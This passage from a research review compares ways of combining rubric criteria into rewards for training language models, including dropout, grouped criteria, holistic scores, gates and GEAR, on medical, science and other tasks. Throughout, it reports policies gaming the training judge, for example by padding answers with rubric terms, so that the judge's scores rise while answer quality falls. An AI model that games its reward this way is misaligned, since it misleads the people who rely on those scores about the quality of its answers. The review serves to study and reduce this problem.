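The program draws a new subset of at least three criteria at every step. It scores all answers to a prompt on the same subset, so their rewards remain comparable. The judge still grades the whole rubric in one call, so dropout requires no extra judging.

To test whether this reduces reward hacking, the researchers trained Qwen3 models on RubricHub's medical and science prompts, with 16 answers per prompt. Throughout training, they tested each policy on either HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult health conversations, or 368 research questions from ResearchQA. The training judge was GPT-4o-mini, and the stronger judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much.

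Without dropout, both judges' scores for the 8-billion-parameter medical model rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept climbing to 72 percent. In science, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak.

The next table shows the stronger judge's average score, in percent, between steps 400 and 600.

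| Model and domain | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 4 billion, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 1.7 billion, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 8 billion, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

At least one level of dropout helped in every row, and the reward on the training task hardly changed. Peak scores were similar with and without dropout, so the benefit came mainly from a smaller decline afterwards. That decline was still large. The 8-billion-parameter science model lost 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 without dropout. The advantage lasted through two full passes over the data in extended 8-billion-parameter runs.

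The medical gains are less certain than the science gains. Nearly every figure comes from a single run, but the researchers did repeat the medical run that trained the 4-billion-parameter model with half the criteria dropped. The repeat averaged 23.1, which is 3.1 points below the first run and about the same as the 23.2 without dropout. The 3.0-point gain in the table may therefore be mostly chance.

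Dropping near-duplicate criteria independently leaves some of their hidden weight in place. If three criteria state the same requirement and each has a 50 percent chance of being left out, all three are left out only 12.5 percent of the time. The researchers therefore grouped criteria with similar wording into blocks and dropped whole blocks, which removes the requirement half the time.

Block dropout scored higher than ordinary dropout in all six comparisons. The gains were 1.5 to 2.2 points in science and varied more across model sizes in medicine, from 0.8 to 2.8 points. The 2.8-point gain again comes from the 4-billion-parameter model and compares the second run of each method. In the first runs, block dropout scored lower than ordinary dropout, 25.1 against 26.2.

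Dropout doesn't favour critical criteria. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, dropout shrinks each answer's average advantage without changing its sign. If training drops five of the ten chest pain criteria at random, and the four easy criteria A meets are among the eight B meets, B still scores higher than A 82 percent of the time.

Dropout adds noise with a variance proportional to $\sum_k w_k^2 d_k^2$, where $d_k$ is the difference between an answer's verdict on criterion $k$ and the group's average. The noise is greatest when an answer's advantage depends on one heavy criterion. The researchers suggest that this slows the learning of tricks that exploit a single criterion, but they treat the idea as motivation, not an established explanation. The noise should affect sound critical advice in the same way if that advice also gets its credit from one heavy criterion. The researchers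 mention exempting some criteria from dropout as a possible extension, but didn't test it.

Even so, dropout seems to have preserved some awareness of the user's context, which the long checklist usually damages. At step 600, the 8-billion-parameter medical model trained with half the criteria dropped met 44.0 percent of the context-awareness criteria, compared with 31.3 percent without dropout. The 4-billion-parameter model showed almost no gain, meeting 34.5 percent with dropout and 34.0 percent without.

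### Conflicting results for changing weights

*Rubric Dropout* also tested POW3R on the medical prompts, where POW3R did worse than ordinary training with fixed weights. Between steps 400 and 600, the stronger judge gave POW3R an average score of 27.0, compared with 28.2 for fixed weights. The training judge overcredited 42.2 percent of criteria with POW3R and 40.4 percent without it. *Rubric Dropout* suggests that POW3R puts the most pressure on the criteria that the policy is learning to exploit.

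This seems to conflict with the gains Huang and colleagues report for Focal Reward, but that method gives the most weight to criteria that the best answers fail, while POW3R favours criteria on which the verdicts vary. Some of that variation may be noise from the judge. Focal Reward also used graded comparisons between answers, so its results may not carry over to yes/no verdicts.

*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* trained a 4-billion-parameter model with GPT-5.5 as the judge, and POW3R did better there. It earned 74.7 percent of the available points on average across four datasets, compared with 73.8 for fixed weights. The choice of judge may explain why. When GPT-5.5 judged the same answers three times, only about 1.3 percent of its verdicts differed from the majority, so most of the variation that POW3R picked up probably came from differences between the answers. GPT-4o-mini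 is a weaker judge and may have given POW3R more noise to amplify.

But that test and the one by Tyagi and colleagues also measured success by rubric criteria, so a policy that had learned to exploit the judge could have scored well. DIVA, another method that weights criteria by how much their scores vary, reached only 73.1 in the test with GPT-5.5, slightly below fixed weights, so variation alone doesn't seem to be a reliable guide for setting weights.

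How weighting methods compare also depends on how long training runs. In *Rubric Dropout*, the best scores were nearly equal, at 31.0 with POW3R and 31.2 with fixed weights, and the difference appeared only after the peak. A method that speeds up learning could therefore look good in a short run and still do worse in a long one. Focal Reward's benchmark gains come from comparing trained models, so they don't show whether quality had begun to fall while the reward was still rising.

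The POW3R result is also weaker evidence than it looks. The rubrics had no category labels, so the researchers left out the step that balances weight within categories. They also used each group's verdicts immediately, whereas the original method smooths the weights over several visits to a prompt. They trained POW3R only once, and its 1.2-point deficit is smaller than the 3.1-point difference between their two 4-billion-parameter dropout runs.

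Focal Reward has broader support, with gains across three models and six benchmarks. Most of those benchmarks rely on AI judges, but GPQA Diamond has definite right answers. The gain there was 0.9 to 1.1 points, or about two more correct answers out of 198 questions.

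## What changes when criteria are combined differently

Several research groups have trained policies to test whether combining the criteria in other ways produces better answers than adding them up, and their results conflict.

### Other ways to combine the verdicts

An all-or-nothing reward is 1 if the answer meets every criterion and 0 otherwise. The reward can also be the answer's lowest score on any criterion. With yes/no verdicts, these two rewards are identical, so the choice between them matters only when the judge gives graded scores.

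Conjunctive groups are less strict. Each group of criteria earns its combined weight if the answer meets all of them and nothing if it misses one, and a program then adds up the groups. If $W_g$ is the total weight of the criteria in group $g$, the reward is

$$R_{\text{groups}} = \frac{\sum_g W_g \prod_{k \in g} v_k}{\sum_g W_g}$$

A gate sets the ordinary sum to zero if the answer misses any criterion marked as essential, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that do banking work, scores its tasks this way. A soft gate can reduce the reward partially. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) multiplies the reward by a smoothed geometric mean of the scores on a few bottom-line criteria. Without the smoothing, scores of 1 and 0.25 on two such criteria would halve the reward.

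The last option is a holistic score, the single rating with the rubric in view that Gunjal and colleagues tested.

In the chest pain example, suppose B meets the four easy criteria that A meets, plus four more, and the criteria are split into two conjunctive groups. The first group contains the call for an ambulance and A's four easy criteria, and the second contains the other five.

| Way of combining | Answer A | Answer B |
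|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| All-or-nothing, or the minimum | 0 | 0 |
| Two conjunctive groups | 0.5 | 0 |
| Gate on the ambulance criterion | 0.5 | 0 |
| Holistic score | depends on the judge | depends on the judge |

All-or-nothing scoring gives both answers the same score. Grouping scores A higher, but only because of how the criteria are divided. Suppose the ambulance criterion shares a group with just one of A's easy criteria, and the other eight form two groups of four. A then completes only the small group and scores 0.2, while B completes one of the larger groups and scores 0.4. With grouping, an answer can also still make up for a failed group by completing another one. The gate avoids this, but someone has to mark the right criteria as essential, and the judge has to grade those criteria correctly.

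### What a group pays for one criterion

Under the sum, making a criterion more likely to be met always raises the expected reward at the same rate. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* works out how a group changes this. If the policy meets each criterion independently, with probability $p_k$, its chance of completing a group is the product of the probabilities in that group. Differentiating the expected reward with respect to one of them gives

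$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{groups}}]}{\partial p_k} = \frac{W_g}{\sum_h W_h} \prod_{j \in g,\; j \neq k} p_j$$

The reward for a criterion now depends on how likely the answer is to meet the rest of its group. For example, in the first group above, which has half the total weight, suppose the policy calls for an ambulance 10 percent of the time and meets each of the four easy criteria 90 percent of the time.

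| Criterion | Rate under the sum | Rate in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Calls for an ambulance | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| One easy criterion | 0.10 | 0.04 |

Within a group, a criterion's rate is inversely proportional to how often the policy already meets it, so the criterion met least often always has the highest rate, as critics of the sum want.

Grouping criteria has a drawback when the policy is weaker. If the policy calls for an ambulance 2 percent of the time and meets the easy criteria half the time, the rate for the call falls to 0.03, less than a third of what the sum would give. Groups reward a policy well for completing a nearly correct response, but poorly when several parts are missing.

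### The same criteria, grouped or rated as a whole

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compares summing the criteria with three alternatives, using the same medical prompts, training judge and optimizer. In the first, DeepSeek-V4-Pro sorted each prompt's criteria into two to five groups without rewording them. The training judge then gave each group a single yes or no, depending on whether the answer met all of its criteria. In the second, the judge read the original checklist and rated the answer from 1 to 10.

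The third is the paper's own method, ProRubric, whose rewritten groups were also used in the comparison of yes/no and four-level verdicts. Each rewritten group ends with a failure clause, which names something, such as delaying urgent care, that makes the group fail whatever else the answer contains. The table shows averages over three runs with the 4-billion-parameter model.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Length in characters |
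|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Groups, original wording | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Holistic score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 | 10,600 |

Grouping the unchanged criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, and the holistic score recovered nearly 40 percent. The worst run with groups scored 31.9, higher than the best run with the sum, which scored 28.4. Coverage also rose slightly, so the policies improved without giving it up.

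The 8-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. Its appropriateness fell from 62.5 before training to 29.5 with the sum, about 41 with groups, 45.8 with ProRubric and 47.6 with the holistic score.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro both grouped the criteria and scored the results, so its scores could have favoured its own groups. But GPT-5.6-luna also scored all three alternatives higher than the sum (20.3 to 22.4, compared with 14.4). When Doubao-lite created ProRubric's groups instead, appropriateness was 38.1, close to the 39.8 from the matching run with DeepSeek-V4-Pro's groups.

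This comparison is the best evidence that how criteria are combined matters, but it is weaker evidence that addition itself causes the harm, because the judge's task also changed. The judge gave around 30 separate verdicts per answer with the sum, two to five with groups, and one with the holistic score. A judge that considers several requirements together may be harder to fool with a bare mention of a CT scan, however its verdicts are combined. A cleaner test would keep the separate verdicts and multiply them within each group.

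Strict conjunction also doesn't seem to be essential. The four-level version of ProRubric did about as well as the yes/no one, and the holistic score has no strict conditions. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* concludes that the better rewards are alike in not scoring each criterion separately and adding up the results. Gunjal and colleagues' best medical result also came from a holistic score.

None of the alternatives came close to the untrained model's appropriateness. In the repeated runs that tracked appropriateness during training, ProRubric scored 50.3 at step 50, compared with 35.9 for the sum, but fell to 35.3 by step 300. The researchers attribute the remaining decline to the addition across groups, which still rewards extra material. But the version with a single group, which has no such addition, scored only 36.9, so addition across groups can't fully explain the decline.

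The judges disagreed on whether training with ProRubric improved the medical answers. In comparisons without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the ProRubric model's answer in 132 pairs and the untrained model's in 64. GPT-5.6-luna chose the ProRubric model's answer in 40 pairs and the untrained model's in 162. For the baby with a fever, the ProRubric model's reply met both consensus criteria and was about half as long as the reply from the policy trained on the sum.

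### One extra criterion

The same paper reports a result that supports the other side. The researchers added one fixed criterion to every checklist. It required the answer to address what the user asked, stay within that scope and suit the person asking. It had the same weight as an average ProRubric group, so it made up between a sixth and a third of the new total weight.

| Reward | Appropriateness without the criterion | With the criterion |
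|---|---|---|
| Sum | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 |
| Holistic score | 36.7 | 44.1 |

Adding this criterion to the ordinary sum helped almost as much as grouping did, and coverage didn't fall. The researchers don't count it as part of their method because it nearly duplicates the consensus criteria used in the test. That is a fair reason, but the criterion is also the kind of important requirement that defenders of the sum say rubrics leave out.

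The criterion seems to work mainly by discouraging padding. The training judge marked it as missed in 54 percent of the untrained model's answers. Adding rubric terms to those answers raised the figure to 82 percent, while deleting the key advice raised it only to 57 percent.

Both the rubric's contents and the way they are combined seem to matter. The criterion helped under every reward, and the alternatives still beat the sum when every reward included it.

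### Length, KL and fine-tuning controls

To test whether long answers explained the fall in appropriateness, the researchers halved the maximum answer length during training with the sum. The resulting answers were 42 percent shorter, at 6,800 characters, but appropriateness barely changed, from 26.0 to 27.1. ProRubric's answers were longer than these and scored almost 10 points higher. When both policies were limited to 2,048 tokens per answer, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the ProRubric policy's answer over the sum policy's in 83 percent of the decided medical pairs.

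The test shows that cutting length by almost half isn't enough. It doesn't rule out some harm from length, because the shortened answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's.

Another possible remedy is a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy's word choices move away from the original model's. The researchers tried three penalty strengths with both rewards.

| Penalty strength | Sum: appropriateness | Sum: coverage | ProRubric: appropriateness | ProRubric: coverage |
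|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0 | 32.1 | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| 0.005 | 25.8 | 28.8 | 36.9 | 30.2 |
| 0.01 | 27.9 | 27.7 | 48.0 | 30.5 |
| 0.04 | 49.3 | 28.4 | 53.6 | 28.4 |

When the criteria were summed, the two weaker penalties reduced coverage and barely improved appropriateness. The strongest penalty restored most of the lost appropriateness, but it left the policy barely changed from the untrained model. ProRubric with a penalty of 0.01 was a better compromise. It kept a 3.9-point gain in coverage and lost 6.1 points of appropriateness.

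The researchers had predicted that ProRubric would lead by at least 10 points at a strength of 0.005 and by at least 5 at 0.04. It led by 11.1 points at 0.005 but by only 4.3 at 0.04.

Supervised fine-tuning on RubricHub's example answers raised both models' appropriateness scores, the larger model's from 62.5 to 75.6. On HealthBench's ordinary criteria, it did about as well as ProRubric. However, it lowered the smaller model's MedQA score by 5.7 points and the larger model's GPQA Diamond score by 12 points.

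So RubricHub's data alone doesn't explain the drop in appropriateness. But this control doesn't show that summing the criteria in particular is the cause, because every reinforcement learning reward in the medical experiments lowered it, including the holistic score.

### Other domains, and a single group

Outside medicine, the researchers measured appropriateness with their four general criteria. The next table shows how much training with the sum changed the model's score from its untrained level, and how many points each alternative gained over the sum.

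| Domain | Change with the sum | Gain from groups, original wording | Gain from holistic score | Gain from ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | 11.0 | – | 13.3 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | 7.6 | 5.1 to 5.9 | 6.8 |
| Science | −11.2 | 2.6 | 0.5 to 3.2 | 7.5 |
| Writing | +16.0 | 1.5 | 7.6 | 8.3 |

In dialogue, changing how the criteria were combined removed most or all of the decline. In science, it recovered at most 3.2 of the 11.2 points lost unless the criteria were also rewritten. Rewriting the science criteria one by one and still adding them up gained only about 2 points. The figures for groups and the holistic score in writing come from one run each.

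*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* suggests that a judge struggles with a list of demanding scientific requirements that must all be met. A simpler reason may be that there was less for grouping to prevent in science, because naming an item without explaining it earned nothing there even with the sum.

Making the groups larger can leave the policy with less to learn from. In one version, ProRubric merged each medical rubric into a single group, so every answer scored 0 or 1. In 63 to 66 percent of the sets of eight answers that GRPO compares, all eight then received the same reward, so the policy learned nothing from them. If every prompt were equally hard, a pass rate of 5 percent would produce about that many ties, since all eight answers would fail with probability $0.95^8$, or 0.66. Appropriateness was 36.9, as good as with several groups, but coverage was 33.5, compared with 35.0 for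 several groups.

### All-or-nothing for instructions

He et al. compared three rewards for training Llama 4 Maverick to follow complex instructions: their all-or-nothing reward, the fraction of criteria met, and an equal mix of the two. They report each trained model's score on their AdvancedIF benchmark as a percentage.

| Reward | Complex single requests | Instructions from earlier turns | System prompts | Average |
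|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 60.7 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 51.4 |
| Fraction met | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 |
| Mixed | 55.7 | 53.3 | 49.5 | 55.7 |
| All-or-nothing | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |

The all-or-nothing reward has the best average, but the benchmark favors it by also counting an answer as a success only if it meets every criterion. A policy that independently meets each of eight criteria 90 percent of the time meets all eight only 43 percent of the time. He et al. acknowledge that the match between reward and benchmark is a likely reason for the result.

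The fraction reward scored highest by 8 points on following instructions from earlier turns, but on complex single requests it left the model 11 points worse than before training. The three scores for the mixed reward average 52.8, not the printed 55.7, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. If 52.8 is right, the mixed reward averaged lower than the fraction reward alone.

When the checklist items are instructions, complete success may be the right goal. If someone asks for five jokes suitable for young children, one unsuitable joke may make the whole response useless. A medical answer that misses one of 30 suggestions is less likely to be worthless.

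### A hard gate and a soft discount

Some criteria only make sense if the answer meets another one. For example, advice on what to do until the ambulance arrives is worth little if the answer never says to call one. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) based their method, GEAR, on this observation. In *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, they found that a hard gate did worse than adding up the criteria, while a softer gate did better.

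Before training, a language model draws a graph for each rubric, linking criteria to the ones they depend on. Each link has a retention factor $\lambda$, the share of credit a criterion keeps when its prerequisite fails. This factor is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 for an activation link, where the second criterion applies only if the first holds.

The judge gives each criterion $i$ a score $p_i$ between 0 and 1. GEAR then works through the graph from the prerequisites onwards, replacing each score with

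$$\hat{q}_i = p_i \prod_{j} \left(\hat{q}_j + (1 - \hat{q}_j)\,\lambda_{ji}\right)$$

where $j$ runs over the prerequisites of $i$. Suppose the judge gives the advice on waiting for the ambulance 0.9. If the call for an ambulance scores only 0.1 and is a strong prerequisite, the factor in brackets is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28, and the advice keeps a score of 0.25. The table shows the other cases.

| Link | Advice score if the call scores 0.9 | If the call scores 0.1 |
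|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Weak prerequisite | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Strong prerequisite | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| Activation | 0.81 | 0.09 |

GEAR reduces how much passing some criteria can make up for failing others, but doesn't prevent it, because it still adds up the adjusted scores. If three of answer B's eight easy criteria depended strongly on the call for an ambulance, B's reward would fall from 0.8 to 0.56, which is above A's 0.5. With five such criteria, it would fall to 0.4, below A's.

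Lv and colleagues trained two models with GRPO, changing only how a program combined the scores. The table gives averages over three runs and three benchmarks covering health, writing and legal reasoning.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard gate | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

The benchmarks use rubrics, but people also preferred answers from the model trained with GEAR to those from the model trained with the sum. They compared 250 pairs of answers and chose GEAR's in 73 percent of the comparisons where they picked a winner. The results also depend on how the graph's links are arranged. With randomly rearranged links, the Qwen model scored 55.8 on the health benchmark, compared with 56.7 for the sum and 62.9 for GEAR.

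In another version, Lv and colleagues wrote each dependency into the text of the criterion and added up the verdicts as usual. Averaged over both models, this version scored 70.2, compared with 66.5 for the original sum and 73.3 for GEAR. Rewording the criteria alone therefore achieved more than half of GEAR's gain over the original sum.

*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* also replaces the rubric's points, using a statistical model from educational testing. The model estimates an answer's overall quality from the pattern of verdicts, giving more weight to criteria that separate good answers from bad ones. On hard and very hard medical and science criteria, the method scored 2.8 to 5.6 points higher than ordinary GRPO. However, the usual form of such a model still uses a weighted sum of the verdicts, so an answer can make up for a missed criterion by meeting others.

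### Vetoes, minimums and other gates

Huang and colleagues tested two strict rewards, a veto and a minimum, as baselines for Focal Reward. Their rubrics mix hard rules, which the judge marks as met or broken, with principles that it scores from 0 to 10. Under the veto, a response earns a reward only if it meets the hard rules. The minimum gives the lowest-scoring criterion the most influence. The figures are averages over six benchmarks.

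| Model | Untrained | Veto | Minimum | Uniform sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.82 | 40.19 | 40.59 | 43.49 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.98 | 53.70 | 53.96 | 58.01 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 54.42 | 61.38 | 61.30 | 65.47 |

Training with either strict reward raised the models' scores, but by 3 to 4 points less than training with the sum. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, the two benchmarks of general requests, accounted for 64 to 84 percent of this shortfall, depending on the model and reward. On AlpacaEval, the largest model scored lower after training with either strict reward than it had before training. On GPQA Diamond and HealthBench, the smallest model did nearly as well with the minimum as with the sum.

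*When the Judge Should Not Decide* (2026) found no measurable effect from a gate on individual reasoning steps. A step normally earned a weighted average of its scores on seven qualities. If its score for logic or factual accuracy fell below 0.5, it earned only the lower of those two scores. The gate may have had little chance to affect the results, because the average over all steps had a weight of 1 in the total reward, compared with 3 for the outcome of the whole answer.

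*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* describes a more successful method that also includes a gate. Its rubrics for questions about images divide the criteria into essential and additional ones. An answer earns nothing if it fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. Otherwise, it receives the weighted sum.

Training a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model with this method, rather than with a reward for the final answer alone, raised its average score over 15 benchmarks on all three training datasets: from 76.4 to 77.7, from 76.4 to 78.1 and from 77.4 to 78.2. These benchmarks mostly have definite answers, so the gains can't come from covering more points. The gate's share of the gains is unknown, because the method also changes how the judge checks each criterion and rescales the scores within each group of answers, and the main experiments don't test the gate separately.

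### Why the results conflict

One explanation is that strict rewards leave the optimizer too little to learn from. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) argues for this reason that GRPO rewards should keep partial credit. The many ties with ProRubric's single group fit this explanation, as does the success of all-or-nothing rewards in He and colleagues' experiment. The untrained model in that experiment already met every criterion on about half the benchmark prompts, and at that rate fewer than 1 percent of groups of eight responses would tie.

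But the single group lost only a little coverage and no appropriateness, despite the many ties. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the strict rewards trailed the sum by at least as much with the largest model as with the smallest, although stronger models should meet strict requirements more easily. Sparse rewards can slow learning, but they don't seem to explain most of the disagreement.

Judge errors are a second possible explanation. If a judge wrongly fails an essential criterion, a gate removes everything else the answer earned, while a sum removes only that criterion's share. Lv and colleagues give this as the likely reason their hard gate did badly, and their training judge was small, with 8 billion parameters. The strict rewards that worked had some protection against such errors. He and colleagues fine-tuned their judge on experts' verdicts, and *Reinforcement Learning with Robust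 Rubric Rewards* used programs for much of the checking.

In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the judge gave one verdict for each group of criteria. Multiplying separate verdicts, as in an all-or-nothing reward, compounds their errors. A single joint verdict avoids this if the joint question is no harder to judge.

Judge errors don't fully account for the failure of the hard gate, though. Lv and colleagues found that, in linked pairs where the judge's own scores counted both the prerequisite and the dependent criterion as met, the hard gate kept only 19 percent of the dependent criterion's score and GEAR kept 27 percent. Some loss is expected because a criterion may have another prerequisite that failed, but 70 percent of dependent criteria had only one prerequisite. In cases that people had labelled, the hard gate kept 23 percent of the deserved credit and GEAR kept 65 percent. Because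 this gate removed so much deserved credit, its poor result is little evidence of how a gate on one or two well-chosen criteria would perform.

The benchmarks might also favour the sum, because many of them are weighted sums themselves. A similar match between benchmark and reward helps explain the AdvancedIF result, where the benchmark and the winning reward both required complete success. This explanation fits the other results less well. Grouping the medical criteria raised coverage, even though coverage is a weighted sum, and GEAR beat the sum on benchmarks that use rubrics. Most of the shortfall for the veto and the minimum was on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, which compare whole answers and don't count criteria.

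The benchmarks may miss the more important effects of a gate. Lv and colleagues and Huang and colleagues measured average quality over many kinds of request, most of which probably involve no single decision as important as calling an ambulance. A gate could lower that average and still protect the few answers where one omission is dangerous. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measured such critical decisions separately, but its experiments didn't include a gate on the critical criteria alone.
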